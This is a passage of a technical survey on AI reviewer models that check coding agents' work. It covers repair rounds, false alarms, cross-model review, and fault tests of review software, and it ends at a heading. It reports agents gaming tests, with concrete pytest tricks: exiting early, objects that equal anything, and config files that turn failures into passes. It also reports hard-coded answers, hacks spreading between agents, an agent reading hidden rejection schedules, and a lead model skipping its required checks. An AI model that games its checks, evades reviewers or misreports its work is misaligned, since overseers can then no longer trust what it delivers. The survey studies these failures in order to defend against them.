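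Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance. The median number of model calls per chain rose by between 8% and 35%, depending on the model, which is a small increase compared with starting over. Eight full attempts produced at least one completed chain 71% of the time, but this takes about eight times the work and some way to choose the right attempt.

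The verdicts came from tests that took around 16 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent to run. These figures exclude the main expense, writing the tests. A company that already had such tests would have little need for a reviewer model.

For every model, the repair rounds also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agent no longer had the conversation in which it had written the code, so it had to work out the design again before changing the code.

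An earlier version of the experiment kept one conversation for the whole chain, and completion rose by 8 to 16 points across five models. GPT-5.6 gained 15 points and GPT-6 Astra gained 16, compared with 1 and 3 when repairs started in a fresh conversation. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 gained about the same in both versions. The two versions define completion differently, but the results suggest that some models repair code better when they still have the conversation in which they wrote it. A wrapper could review the code in a fresh session and return the findings to the original session for repair.

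In this earlier version, the next request failed between 3% and 12% of the time after a successful repair, and between 23% and 31% after an unsuccessful one. The repaired mistakes were probably milder to begin with, so not all of this difference comes from the repair.

### Named tests and repeated rejections

Agents repaired more mistakes when the message included the names of the failing tests. In a continuous conversation, adding the names raised the share of mistakes that GPT-5.6 repaired in one round from 30% to 46%, and Kimi K3 improved by the same amount. Repeating the message without the names took about three rounds to achieve as much, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds.

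The difference was larger in fresh conversations. Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes with the names and 16.8% without them. Even after four rounds of the bare message, it had repaired only 28.8%. However, it broke a working test in 12% of rounds with the names, compared with 7% without them, because it changed more code.

The agents saw only the names of the tests, so they couldn't copy expected answers as the date-parser agent did. But they could often guess the missing requirement from a test's name. So in a wrapper, a reviewer's findings are more useful than its verdict, and money is better spent on improving the explanation than on another round.

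### False alarms

Real reviewers also reject correct work. To measure the effect of this, the researchers sent the same failure message after a randomly chosen share of correct submissions, while still reporting every real failure. They used 100 chains for each setting.

| Model and setting | No feedback | No false alarms | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
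| GPT-5.6, one conversation | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one conversation | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra, fresh conversations | 52% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fresh conversations | 69% | 76% | 71% | 67% |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten did little harm within a single conversation, where only 1% to 2% of needless repairs broke the code. In fresh conversations, needless repairs broke a working test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases at the lower false-alarm rate. At the higher rate, most or all of the benefit of feedback disappeared, and needless repairs accounted for a quarter to a third of model calls.

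The researchers had to rerun the single-conversation version because they had left files containing the schedule of false alarms in a folder that the agent could read. In the first run, GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts. It resubmitted its work unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms, compared with 1.4% once the researchers had moved the files. A wrapper should therefore store its records where the agent can't read them, particularly if they show which rejections the agent can ignore.

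Nobody has run these chains with a model reviewer supplying the verdicts, but the review experiment gives some idea of the likely results. Opus 5.5 would send the failure message after fewer than a quarter of real mistakes, so it could recover only a small part of the 8-point average gain. GPT-6 Astra would catch more mistakes but also reject over half of the correct work. In fresh conversations, false alarms at about that rate left no clear benefit, even when every real mistake was reported.

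## Comparisons of agent output with and without a reviewer

The simplest way to measure a real reviewer's effect is to test a draft before and after the reviewer changes it. Xiang and colleagues did this with 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex) each wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

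### Two models and six combinations

The reviewer was given the problem and the draft, but it had no tests and couldn't run code. It always had to return a complete program rather than just accept or reject the draft, though it could return the draft unchanged.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems passed | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
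| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

Both reviewers improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but neither improved Claude's. The two gains are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.001 with Claude as reviewer and p = 0.022 with GPT-5.5 as reviewer). Claude's drafts got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, though this loss is only just significant (p = 0.046).

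In one of the regressions, Claude's program computed the median of a moving window by keeping the numbers in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a heap, and the new program failed. When GPT-5.5 reviewed one of its own programs, it deleted a small range check that handled an edge case. But it also fixed a Claude draft that had used the wrong method for a tree problem.

Xiang and colleagues think that helpful reviews repair one detail and harmful ones rewrite the whole program. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't count how often each reviewer rewrote a program. They also cite one repair as an example of Claude's careful editing, although their table lists GPT-5.5 as the reviewer in that case. The prompt may also have encouraged needless rewrites, because it told reviewers to look for inefficiencies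 as well as bugs.

### The break-even point

To help, a rewriting reviewer needs a fix rate f and a regression rate r such that f/r exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the writer's pass rate. The counts above give these values:

| Writer and reviewer | f | r | f/r | Ratio needed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 26 ÷ 33 = 78.8% | 5 ÷ 83 = 6.0% | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 21 ÷ 33 = 63.6% | 6 ÷ 83 = 7.2% | 8.8 | 2.5 |
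| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 3 ÷ 10 = 30.0% | 3 ÷ 106 = 2.8% | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 3 ÷ 10 = 30.0% | 13 ÷ 106 = 12.3% | 2.4 | 10.6 |

When Claude reviewed its own work, it fixed as many drafts as it broke. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke 13 that had worked. Only ten drafts had failed before the review, so even repairing all of them would have left a net loss of three.

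GPT-5.5 also broke a larger share of Claude's good programs than of its own. This could be chance, since there were so few cases, but Cuadron and Gupta found a similar pattern in their review experiment: GPT models rejected their own correct code far less often than other models' correct code. A reviewer may be more likely to replace a correct solution that differs from the one it would have written.

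### Reviewing or simply using the stronger model

Claude alone passed two more problems than the best combination in which GPT-5.5 wrote the programs, at about half the cost and in less time. A team with access to both models would therefore have done best to have Claude write the programs without a reviewer.

Adding Claude's review to GPT-5.5's drafts cost about $1.40 per net fix, and adding GPT-5.5's own review cost about $0.95. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude as the writer solved 23 more problems for less than four cents extra per problem attempted, or about $0.18 per additional success.

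When reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, Claude may often have solved the problem again and made little use of the draft. Its review added $0.25 and 74 seconds per problem, while solving a problem from the beginning cost $0.23 and took 86 seconds. Having the draft didn't raise Claude's score.

The final pass rate also depended much more on the reviewer than on the writer. It was about 90% or 91% when Claude reviewed and 83% or 84% when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 did no better reviewing Claude's drafts than its own, even though 91% of Claude's were already correct. This would make sense if the reviewer largely wrote its own version of the program.

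GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts doesn't fit this explanation so well. If it had ignored each draft and started again, it should have passed about 72% of the problems, but it passed 84.5%. Perhaps finding a mistake in a draft is easier than avoiding it while writing.

Part of the gain may also be unrelated to programming. One of Claude's 26 fixes only removed the formatting marks around the code so that the grading program could read it, which a short script could do. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many fixes were of this kind. If ten of GPT-5.5's 33 failures were only formatting errors, its real pass rate would be 80%, and both reviewers would look much less useful. A fairer baseline would clean up the formatting automatically and let GPT-5.5 attempt each problem twice, although someone would then have to choose between its two answers.

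The paper's direct comparison of Claude reviewing Codex with Codex reviewing Claude is inconclusive. Thirteen problems passed only when Claude was the reviewer and five only when GPT-5.5 was, a difference that isn't significant after correction (p = 0.14). Since the two models differ in ability, the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of having the better model last. The paper has stronger evidence about how each review changed the drafts it received.

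In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang concludes from the results, "You always want a more capable model to review your work." Farrag's findings give this some support. When asked to judge, explain and fix short programs, Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4% of the correct ones, while the weaker Qwen 3.8 Flash rejected 18.4%. But GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts, so a reviewer doesn't always have to be more capable than the writer. And if a more capable model is available, the team needs a reason not to have it write the code.

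One good reason to pair a cheap writer with a strong reviewer would be that the two together cost less than the strong model would as the writer. In this experiment, the two writers differed so little in cost that Claude's review would have had to cost less than four cents to save money. Coding agents are more promising for such savings because an agent may need hundreds of steps to write a patch and a reviewer far fewer to check it. In the Terminal-Bench study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, for example, a separate reviewer added at most 25% to the cost of a run.

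### One reviewer, two reviewers and a critic

GPT-5.5's success at reviewing itself doesn't seem typical. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tried several forms of review on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. The model passed 77% of the problems without review. The figure was the same when the model criticised and revised its own program, and when a separate copy reviewed the program and the writer then edited it once. With two independent reviewers, it was 75%.

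A more elaborate system, with three reviewers and a fourth agent that combined their reports, did better and passed 82%. Qiu and Gill designed another elaborate system, with one reviewer and one critic, that passed 87%. The critic checks the review before the writer sees it, and the reviewer and critic exchange messages until they agree. The writer then edits the program, and the process repeats until the reviewer and critic find no faults.

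Qiu and Gill attribute the gain to the structured disagreement between reviewer and critic. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that disagreement, because the single reviewer led to only one edit while their own system allowed repeated edits. The extra rounds could account for some or all of the difference.

Agreement between the two agents was also a poor sign of quality. When Qiu and Gill compared the agents' comments with those of human reviewers on 100 real pull requests, the first version of their system scored lower than a single reviewer (an F1 of 0.46 against 0.50). In one case, the critic raised a real bug and then withdrew it after a confident reply that cited no code. Requiring both agents to cite code for their positions raised the score to 0.53. A wrapper that lets two reviewers discuss a patch should therefore record dropped objections as well as the final verdict.

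### Whole repositories

Results on contest problems may not carry over to patches in large projects. Qiu and Gill also tested their system on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running it in Claude Code with the usual tools. It solved 75.2% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% for Claude Code alone and 72.6% for the system with four reviewing agents.

The agent with a reviewer solved 18 more tasks than the unreviewed agent and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Qiu and Gill don't report a significance test. Each system wrote its own patches from scratch, so the results don't show how many patches the reviewer fixed or broke. With the same token budget, the unreviewed agent could have attempted each task four times, but nobody compared the reviewed system with that.

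Two of the tasks show how review can help and harm. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, clearing a chart made hidden axis labels reappear. The unreviewed agent restored the settings after the program had already deleted them, and its patch failed. In the reviewed run, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic objected and the agent prevented the deletion instead. In the astronomy library Astropy, the task was to add an option for writing header rows to a table. The unreviewed agent did this in 24 lines and passed. In the reviewed run, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as irrelevant. The agent then rewrote code it hadn't been asked to change, and the patch failed.

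*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired comparison on the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 wrote a patch for each of the 500 tasks, then reviewed it in a second pass, following written procedures for checking assumptions and tracing what the code would do. It wasn't allowed to run tests.

The number of passing patches rose from 407 to 413 after review, with eight fixes and two regressions, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.109). Review fixed only 8.6% of failing patches (f), though it also broke only 0.5% of passing ones (r). In the contest experiment, the same model repaired 64% of its failing programs. The two studies used different prompts and effort settings, but the gap suggests that review without running code is much less effective in a large project.

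The benchmark's score may miss some of the benefit of review. GPT-5.5 changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after review, and Zhai and colleagues classified 60 of these changes as possible improvements. Running the code supported nine of these classifications. In one, the original patch for the documentation tool Sphinx had lost the comma that Python needs in a one-item tuple. Most of the other classifications are based only on reading the code.

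The two regressions would have been hard for a wrapper to catch. In one, GPT-5.5 removed part of its own fix. In the other, it added a check that used a variable before giving it a value. Both patches passed all the benchmark's tests of older features (40 in one case and 25 in the other) and failed only the test for the reported issue. A wrapper therefore needs a test of the requested change as well as the project's existing tests. It should run that test on the patch from before the review and the one from after, so that it can return to the earlier patch if the review broke it.

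This experiment did not include an ordinary review for comparison, so the written procedures may have made no difference. A smaller experiment by the same researchers suggests the same. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 33 of 44 selected tasks without review, 32 after an ordinary review and 33 after a review with the procedures. The ordinary review took ten minutes on average, and the review with the procedures took almost 14. Both reviewers continued the conversation in which Claude had written the patch. That arrangement made reviewers too generous in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, so a reviewer that started a new conversation might have done better.

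Running tests seems to be more useful. *EviACT* (2026) describes a repair system that runs tests for the reported issue on each patch and returns any failures to the agent. If the patch keeps failing, the system searches for the fault in a different part of the code. The system did this on about 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and the agent then solved 24% of those tasks. The reported gain of 3.6 percentage points (15% × 24%) assumes that none of them would have passed without the new search.

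A test-based reviewer also needs a rule for when it has no useful test. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests and another repairs the patch. The test writer gets up to five attempts to produce tests that fail on the original code, and if it doesn't succeed, the system keeps the first patch. This seems sensible given the contest results, where a reviewer with no evidence of a fault rewrote working programs.

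Gains were larger with the separate reviewer on Terminal-Bench and with the always-correct verdicts that Cuadron and Gupta supplied. Neither Qiu and Gill nor Zhai and colleagues gave the unreviewed agent the reviewer's budget for a fresh attempt, so neither comparison on SWE-bench Verified shows that review is the best use of that budget.

### Review of gamed code

Overall pass rates don't show whether review reduces gaming. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly in teams of agents. The researchers first gave open models documents about how the test program works, then trained them with a reward for passing tests. After these models learned to cheat, the researchers placed them in teams with models that hadn't had this training.

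The cheats exploit pytest, a common program for running Python tests. A solution can end the test run early and report success before pytest records any failure. It can return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects. Or it can add a configuration file that changes failures into passes in the report.

Hu and colleagues count a submission as a confirmed hack only if a detector finds one of these tricks in the code, the submission passes the ordinary tests, and it fails under a stricter program that doesn't use pytest. The stricter program calls the solution directly in a separate process and compares its output with the expected answer as text. Neither a detected trick nor a strict-check failure is enough by itself, because the trick might never run and a submission can fail the strict check for unrelated reasons.

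The researchers read 400 randomly chosen submissions that met these conditions and agreed that all of them were hacks. This shows that the criterion raises few false alarms, but not how many hacks it misses. It would miss a solution with copied answers, such as the hard-coded date parser, because the strict program uses the same inputs as the ordinary tests and the solution would pass both.

In the review experiments, a planner described how to solve each problem and a coder implemented the plan. The planner was a trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and about 72% of its plans included a hack, nearly always openly. The table shows how often some of the coders, given these plans and no review, submitted at least one confirmed hack. With an honest planner, the rate was never above 1%.

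| Coder | One attempt | Repeated attempts, with the planner revising its plan |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The first remedy was self-review. Before each submission, the researchers asked the coder whether its program solved the problem or exploited the grader, and told it to rewrite the program if necessary. This lowered the hacking rate of every coder they tested, but most still submitted some hacks.

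Another of their experiments suggests a reason. One trained model correctly identified the tricks as hacks when asked factual questions about them, but when the researchers presented the same tricks as something it was considering for its own solution, it often claimed that they prevented cheating. A model may therefore recognise a trick as a hack in general and still approve it in its own solution.

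The second remedy was a separate verifier, which accepted or rejected each submission before delivery. The verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers let more through when their prompt stated that all the automated tests had passed. With this information, they were generally more likely to accept hacks from the commercial models than from the open ones, perhaps because the commercial models write more convincing code.

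This is consistent with the finding by Guo and colleagues that official test results help reviewers. Their tests were reliable, whereas a hacked submission in this experiment had faked the result that the verifier saw. A wrapper should give the reviewer test results only if the submission couldn't have influenced them.

In the third arrangement, the verifier sent its objections back to the team. The coder had up to four attempts to pass the tests, and the verifier then checked the passing program. A rejection started another round, with at most four rejections per problem. Every verifier reduced the number of delivered hacks, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero for all the coders.

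The strictest verifiers let almost no hacks through, but they also rejected some real solutions, which Hu and colleagues identified by checking submissions by hand. The coder could try again after a mistaken rejection, so some of these problems may still have ended with a good solution. The experiments measured hacks and mistaken rejections, so they don't show whether the teams solved more problems with a verifier than without one.

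Repeated rounds also give a cheating coder more chances to get a hack accepted. If a verifier accepted 10% of hacks at random and a coder submitted four in a row, at least one would be accepted 34% of the time. A wrapper that has already rejected a patch for gaming should probably not treat the next version as if it came from a new agent.

### How one cheat leads to others

A hack that gets past the verifier can lead other agents to cheat if they see it. When Hu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 five passing programs from the cheating Qwen model as examples, it produced hacks for 74% of new problems. GPT-5.5 did so for only 0.2%. GPT-5.5 cheated more often when it could see why its first attempt had failed. With ten examples, it cheated in a quarter of these cases.

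Hu and colleagues also worked out when hacks will spread through a chain of agents that each learn from the previous one's passing programs. Let k be the number of example programs an agent sees. Let θ be the probability that it submits a successful hack when exactly one of those examples is a hack, and u the probability that its program passes when none is. While hacks are still rare, their share of the passing programs changes at each step by the factor

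```
R = kθ / u
```

Hacks become more common if R is greater than 1 and die out if R is less than 1. For example, an agent that sees five examples, has θ = 0.2 and passes half the problems by itself has an R of 2, so the share of hacks would double at each step. A more capable agent has a larger u, which lowers R because its honest solutions crowd out the hacks.

A verifier between the agents changes the factor to

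```
R with verifier = R × (share of hacks accepted / share of other passing programs accepted)
```

A verifier that accepts 10% of hacks and 90% of other programs would reduce the factor in the example from 2 to 0.22, and the hacks would die out. One that accepts 30% of hacks and only 50% of other programs would reduce it to 1.2, and the hacks would still spread. Rejecting honest programs therefore does harm here beyond the lost work, because it removes examples that dilute the hacks. The formula assumes that agents choose their examples at random, that the verifier's accuracy stays the same, and that the next agent never sees a rejected program.

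That last assumption matters a great deal, as Vaid (2026) showed in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. His agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. He told the agents not to write special code for that test. They could submit an honest program that failed or report that the test was faulty. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

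Working alone, the agents cheated 7% of the time. In most team experiments, they could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

In one experiment, a second GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each submission and decided its label. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", also cheated.

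Vaid's abstract is a little too pessimistic in describing rejection as offering little protection. The 34% rate after a rejected cheat is far below the rate after an accepted one, but far above the 6% of agents who cheated in a team with an empty record and no mention of what counts as accepted. These rates come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. The same reviewer would presumably also have rejected most of the 59 new cheats, which might have kept them out of the final product, but the team would still have lost the work.

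Agents probably copy rejected cheats because these still show them a method that passes the test, while the honest programs around them all fail. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record, but he hasn't tested this. Correcting an acceptance afterwards helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the agent.

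The timing and place of a warning made a large difference. After the same warning from a teammate in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record already listed it as accepted. When an honest agent put a note about the faulty test above its own code in the record, the note had almost no effect. A reviewer's objection is therefore likely to do more good if it reaches the other agents as a message before the wrapper accepts the patch.

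The acceptance rule can also encourage gaming. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without having seen any cheat. Vaid recommends accepting a submission only after it passes hidden tests.

These rates aren't estimates for ordinary work, because every problem had a test that honest code couldn't pass. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks readily and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did, so a team can't assume that one company's models are always safer.

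Starting a new session reduced the effect of exposure to an accepted cheat. Vaid gave agents a second problem, this time with nothing in the record. When agents stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those exposed to an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had an empty record on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A wrapper that rejects a patch for gaming could therefore give a new session the task, the requirements and the reviewer's objection, but not the rejected code.

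## Fault tests of the review software itself

A faulty wrapper can approve code that the reviewer never checked. If a bug cuts the date-parser patch off halfway, just before the hard-coded dates, the reviewer finds nothing wrong with the half it receives, and the wrapper records a clean review. The same can happen when a reviewer crashes or returns nothing, if the wrapper treats the lack of complaints as approval.

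These failures are hard to notice because they also reduce false alarms. If a quarter of all reviews fail silently, a reviewer that would catch 80% of faulty patches and reject 20% of good ones catches only 60% and rejects 15%. Developers have no reason to suspect that a quarter of their patches went unreviewed.

In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested for such failures by causing them on purpose. Their software, OpenTerminalAgent, runs Codex, Claude and other coding agents behind one interface. When one agent finishes a turn, an agent from another company reviews its answer. The review is advisory, since the user already has the answer and the reviewer can't change it.

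### Six conditions for a complete review

Xu and Chen count a review as complete only if it meets six conditions. The table shows a fault that would violate each one.

| Condition | Fault | What the software did |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Separate allowance | The reviewer draws on the same subscription as the coding agent | Refused to start the review |
| Time limit | The reviewer answers too late, or someone cancels the review | Recorded a timeout or cancellation, but missed one kind of cancellation before a repair |
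| Restricted abilities | The launch settings let the reviewer write files | Refused to start the review |
| Complete input | The reviewer receives only part of the material | Counted the review as complete before a repair |
| Usable verdict | The reviewer returns nothing, or crashes after giving a verdict | Recorded a failure for the empty answer, but accepted the crash before a repair |
| Lasting record | The software doesn't save how the reviewer's process ended | Left the researchers unable to check past reviews |

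Xu and Chen require the separate allowance because they want to know when a review is worth using a second subscription's limited allowance. It has little to do with whether a review is sound, but it has a practical benefit. In one attempt, the other company's reviewer could still run after the coding agent had used up its own allowance.

The other five conditions matter to any wrapper. When a review fails one of them, the software records the kind of failure instead of "no problem found". This is useful because different failures need different fixes. For example, retrying may fix a timeout but not a bug that cuts off the input every time.

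### Three faults that counted as success

For most of these tests, the researchers replaced the reviewer with a simulated process so they could control when each fault occurred. The rest of the review software was real. They ran every test twice, once with the code that reads Claude's answers and once with the code that reads Codex's.

In the input test, the simulated reviewer should have received 300,000 characters but got only 1%, half, 99%, or all but the last character. Each time it returned a verdict that looked clean, and an older version of the software counted all four reviews as complete. A reviewer could therefore have approved a long answer after reading 3,000 characters of it. The repaired version records a delivery failure in all four cases. It rejects even a one-character loss, which will rarely matter, because a program can check whether the input is complete much more easily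 than it can judge which losses are harmless.

The cancellation fault occurred in the last step of a review. After a process ends, the program that started it must collect its exit status, a number that is zero if all went well. If someone cancelled the review during this step, the software still counted the review as complete because it had already read the verdict. The software now checks for cancellation and for the deadline until the step is over.

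In the third case, the reviewer gave a well-formed verdict and then ended with an error status, and the software accepted the verdict. Xu and Chen now treat any error status as a failure, whatever the reviewer wrote. This rule will discard some good verdicts, but replacing one usually takes only one more review. That seems reasonable compared with trusting a process that failed for an unknown reason.

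The tests show that the repaired software handles these particular faults, but not how often the faults occur in real use, because each test was a single planned case and no real model took part. Xu also develops OpenTerminalAgent and hasn't released its code, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

### Why 25 observations had to be set aside

Xu and Chen discovered the crash fault only after they had begun a larger study of whether a very small model could predict which turns don't need a review. The small model's only inputs are facts such as the task type, the answer length and whether errors occurred. The reviewer still runs on every turn, so the researchers can count how many important findings they would have missed by following the small model's predictions.

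If a reviewer crashed and the software recorded no finding, the silent failure would distort this count by making that review look safe to skip. The researchers had collected 25 formal observations, and two more were pending, when a test revealed this fault. Every version of the software they had used for the collection had it.

Xu and Chen couldn't remove just the affected observations, because the software hadn't saved the exit status of each review. Perhaps none of the 25 reviews had crashed, but they had no way to find out. They therefore kept all 27 records for auditing, excluded them from the analysis and started again from zero. They set the rule for this before looking at any labels, so they couldn't have kept or dropped observations to suit a result. By 7 October 2026 they had eight new observations and had reported no results about the small model.

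A company with the same gap in its logs would be worse off, because it couldn't tell which merged patches had received a proper review. The new records include the exit status, the start and end times, the reason the process ended, and whether the input arrived in full. They also include the model name that the reviewer's program reported, since an audit had found that the configured name didn't prove which model had answered. If a required entry is missing, the review doesn't count.

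### The pilot

Before the larger study, Xu and Chen ran a pilot with real reviewers. An agent wrote the tasks, which involved analysing one real codebase, for example to locate a bug or find gaps in its tests. Of 23 attempts, 20 produced both a complete answer and a complete review. A separate Claude Opus 5 session then checked each review against the source code, without being told which model had written what. It labelled a turn "material" if acting on one of the reviewer's findings would make a substantial difference, such as correcting a false technical claim.

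Eight of the 20 turns had a material finding. With so few turns, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 64%.

This doesn't show that review led to better software. The tasks didn't change any code, nobody acted on the findings, and no tests compared the work before and after. The label records a model's single judgment of what a finding would achieve if someone acted on it. A turn also needed only one material finding to count, so mistaken findings in the same review didn't lower the score. In the contest experiment by Xiang and colleagues, reviewers that fixed some programs also broke others, and the pilot couldn't have detected such damage.

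The pilot also doesn't show which company's model reviews better. Codex reported material findings on six of Claude's ten answers, and Claude reported them on two of Codex's ten. But the two groups had different tasks, the researchers didn't randomise the order, and the judge was a Claude model. Xu and Chen point out that a judge biased towards Claude would have produced the opposite pattern. That makes judge bias a less likely explanation, but the tasks or their order could still account for the difference.

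### Reviewers that change the files under review

The condition on restricted abilities had to be tested with real agents, so Xu and Chen created disposable repositories and asked the reviewers to write to them. Claude had no tools for writing. Codex, running in its read-only mode, tried to edit files and to write through shell commands in all five of its trials, and every attempt failed. None of the ten repositories changed. Because Codex was told to write, its trials test its sandbox rather than its behaviour. The trials cover one version of each program and can't rule out that a write would occasionally succeed.

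A reviewer with write access may edit files even when nobody asks it to. *An AI code reviewer can change the evidence* (The Daily AI Pulse, 2026) describes a case that a contributor to Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, reported in a GitHub issue on 25 October 2026. In three of four review runs, a reviewing model changed a source file in the pull request to see how the code behaved, then restored it. Other reviewers were working in the same folder at the time. After each run, Git reported no changes, because it compares the current files with the last commit and does not record edits in between.

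In the date-parser example, one reviewer might remove the list of fixed answers to check whether the tests depend on it. If a second reviewer reads the file before the first puts the list back, it finds no hard-coded dates and reports no problem. The wrapper then has a clean verdict on code that the agent never submitted.

The report doesn't show that any reviewer read a temporary edit, and four runs are too few to estimate how common such edits are. But Tessl's *review*, a published copy of Qwen Code's review instructions, describes an earlier incident in which a reviewer read another reviewer's experimental change and a leftover test file, and nearly reported a critical fault in code that had not been committed. It caught the mistake only when it checked the committed version.

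After that incident, the developers had reviewers run their experiments in separate copies of the project. The Daily AI Pulse found instructions to do this in the source code the day after the October report, so telling a model where to make its edits is probably not enough. The wrapper has to enforce the separation. It can have reviewers read each file from a fixed commit, which isn't affected by changes in the working folder. Comparing the files before and after the review would miss edits that had been undone. Modification times can show that somebody wrote to a file, but not who read it in the meantime.

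### Reviews without a reader

Qwen Code once approved a pull request that none of its review agents had read. Its instructions told the model in charge to run checks against this, but the model ran none of them. According to Tessl, the developers replaced those checks with a program that examines the logs of every agent's tool calls. The agents don't write these logs and can't edit them.

The program first works out which reviewers the pull request requires. It then looks for reviewers that never started, reviewers whose prompt didn't say where the diff was, reviewers that never opened the diff, and parts of the patch that no reviewer covered. If it finds a gap, the review can't continue until another agent has filled it. If a gap can't be filled, for example because a single line is too long for the reading tool, the review can still report faults but can't approve the patch.

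The instructions also deal with reviewers that write only "No issues found," which could come from a careful reviewer or from one that did nothing. Each reviewer therefore has to name what it examined. One that doesn't gets a second chance. If it fails again, its subject (security, for example) is listed as unreviewed, which also rules out approval. These rules establish that a reviewer opened the patch and claimed to have examined something, but not that it understood the code.

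Ordinary scripts can have the same weakness. A script that checks for failed tests will pass if the coding agent deletes all the tests. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call this vacuity, meaning that a check passes because the thing it should check is missing. They found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent workflows, all in code that had shipped and passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for sources on a known list, so it never checked invented cases from other sources.

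A wrapper can prevent the simplest form of this by requiring that the expected tests exist and ran. Missing or unreadable files are harder to handle, because either the patch or the checker could be at fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues decide based on who was allowed to write the file. The patch fails if the coding agent was allowed to write it, but if the file belongs to the checker, the check itself has failed and gives no verdict on the patch.

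### Rules for a wrapper

These cases suggest a stricter version of the step in the control loop where the reviewer checks the patch:

```
snapshot = a fixed commit that contains the patch
run the reviewer on snapshot, with a time limit and no write access
give it a disposable copy for tests and experiments

the verdict counts only if
    the reviewer received the whole input
    its process ended normally and on time, and nobody cancelled it
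    the logs show that it opened every part of the patch
    its answer is ACCEPT, REJECT or UNCERTAIN
    the patch about to go out is identical to snapshot

otherwise record the kind of failure and hold the patch
```

A reviewer with no write access needs the disposable copy to add a test for a fourth date format. The last condition on the verdict covers the case where an agent keeps editing after the review starts, since even an honest verdict would then apply to an older patch.

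Under these rules, an outage at the reviewer's provider stops unattended work. A team might let minor changes through during the outage, but it should record them as unreviewed, not as approved.

A team can test its own wrapper much as Xu and Chen did, by replacing the reviewer with a short script that cuts off its input, returns nothing or crashes after answering ACCEPT. This needs no model calls, so the team could repeat it after every change to the wrapper. However, it will only find faults that somebody thought to try. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of it.

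## Evidence from reviewers in daily use

Real pull requests contain faults that no tester thought to plant, but nobody knows in advance which pull requests are faulty, so a company can't calculate its reviewer's catch rate. Companies and researchers instead measure what they can observe, such as how often developers change their code after the reviewer comments.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

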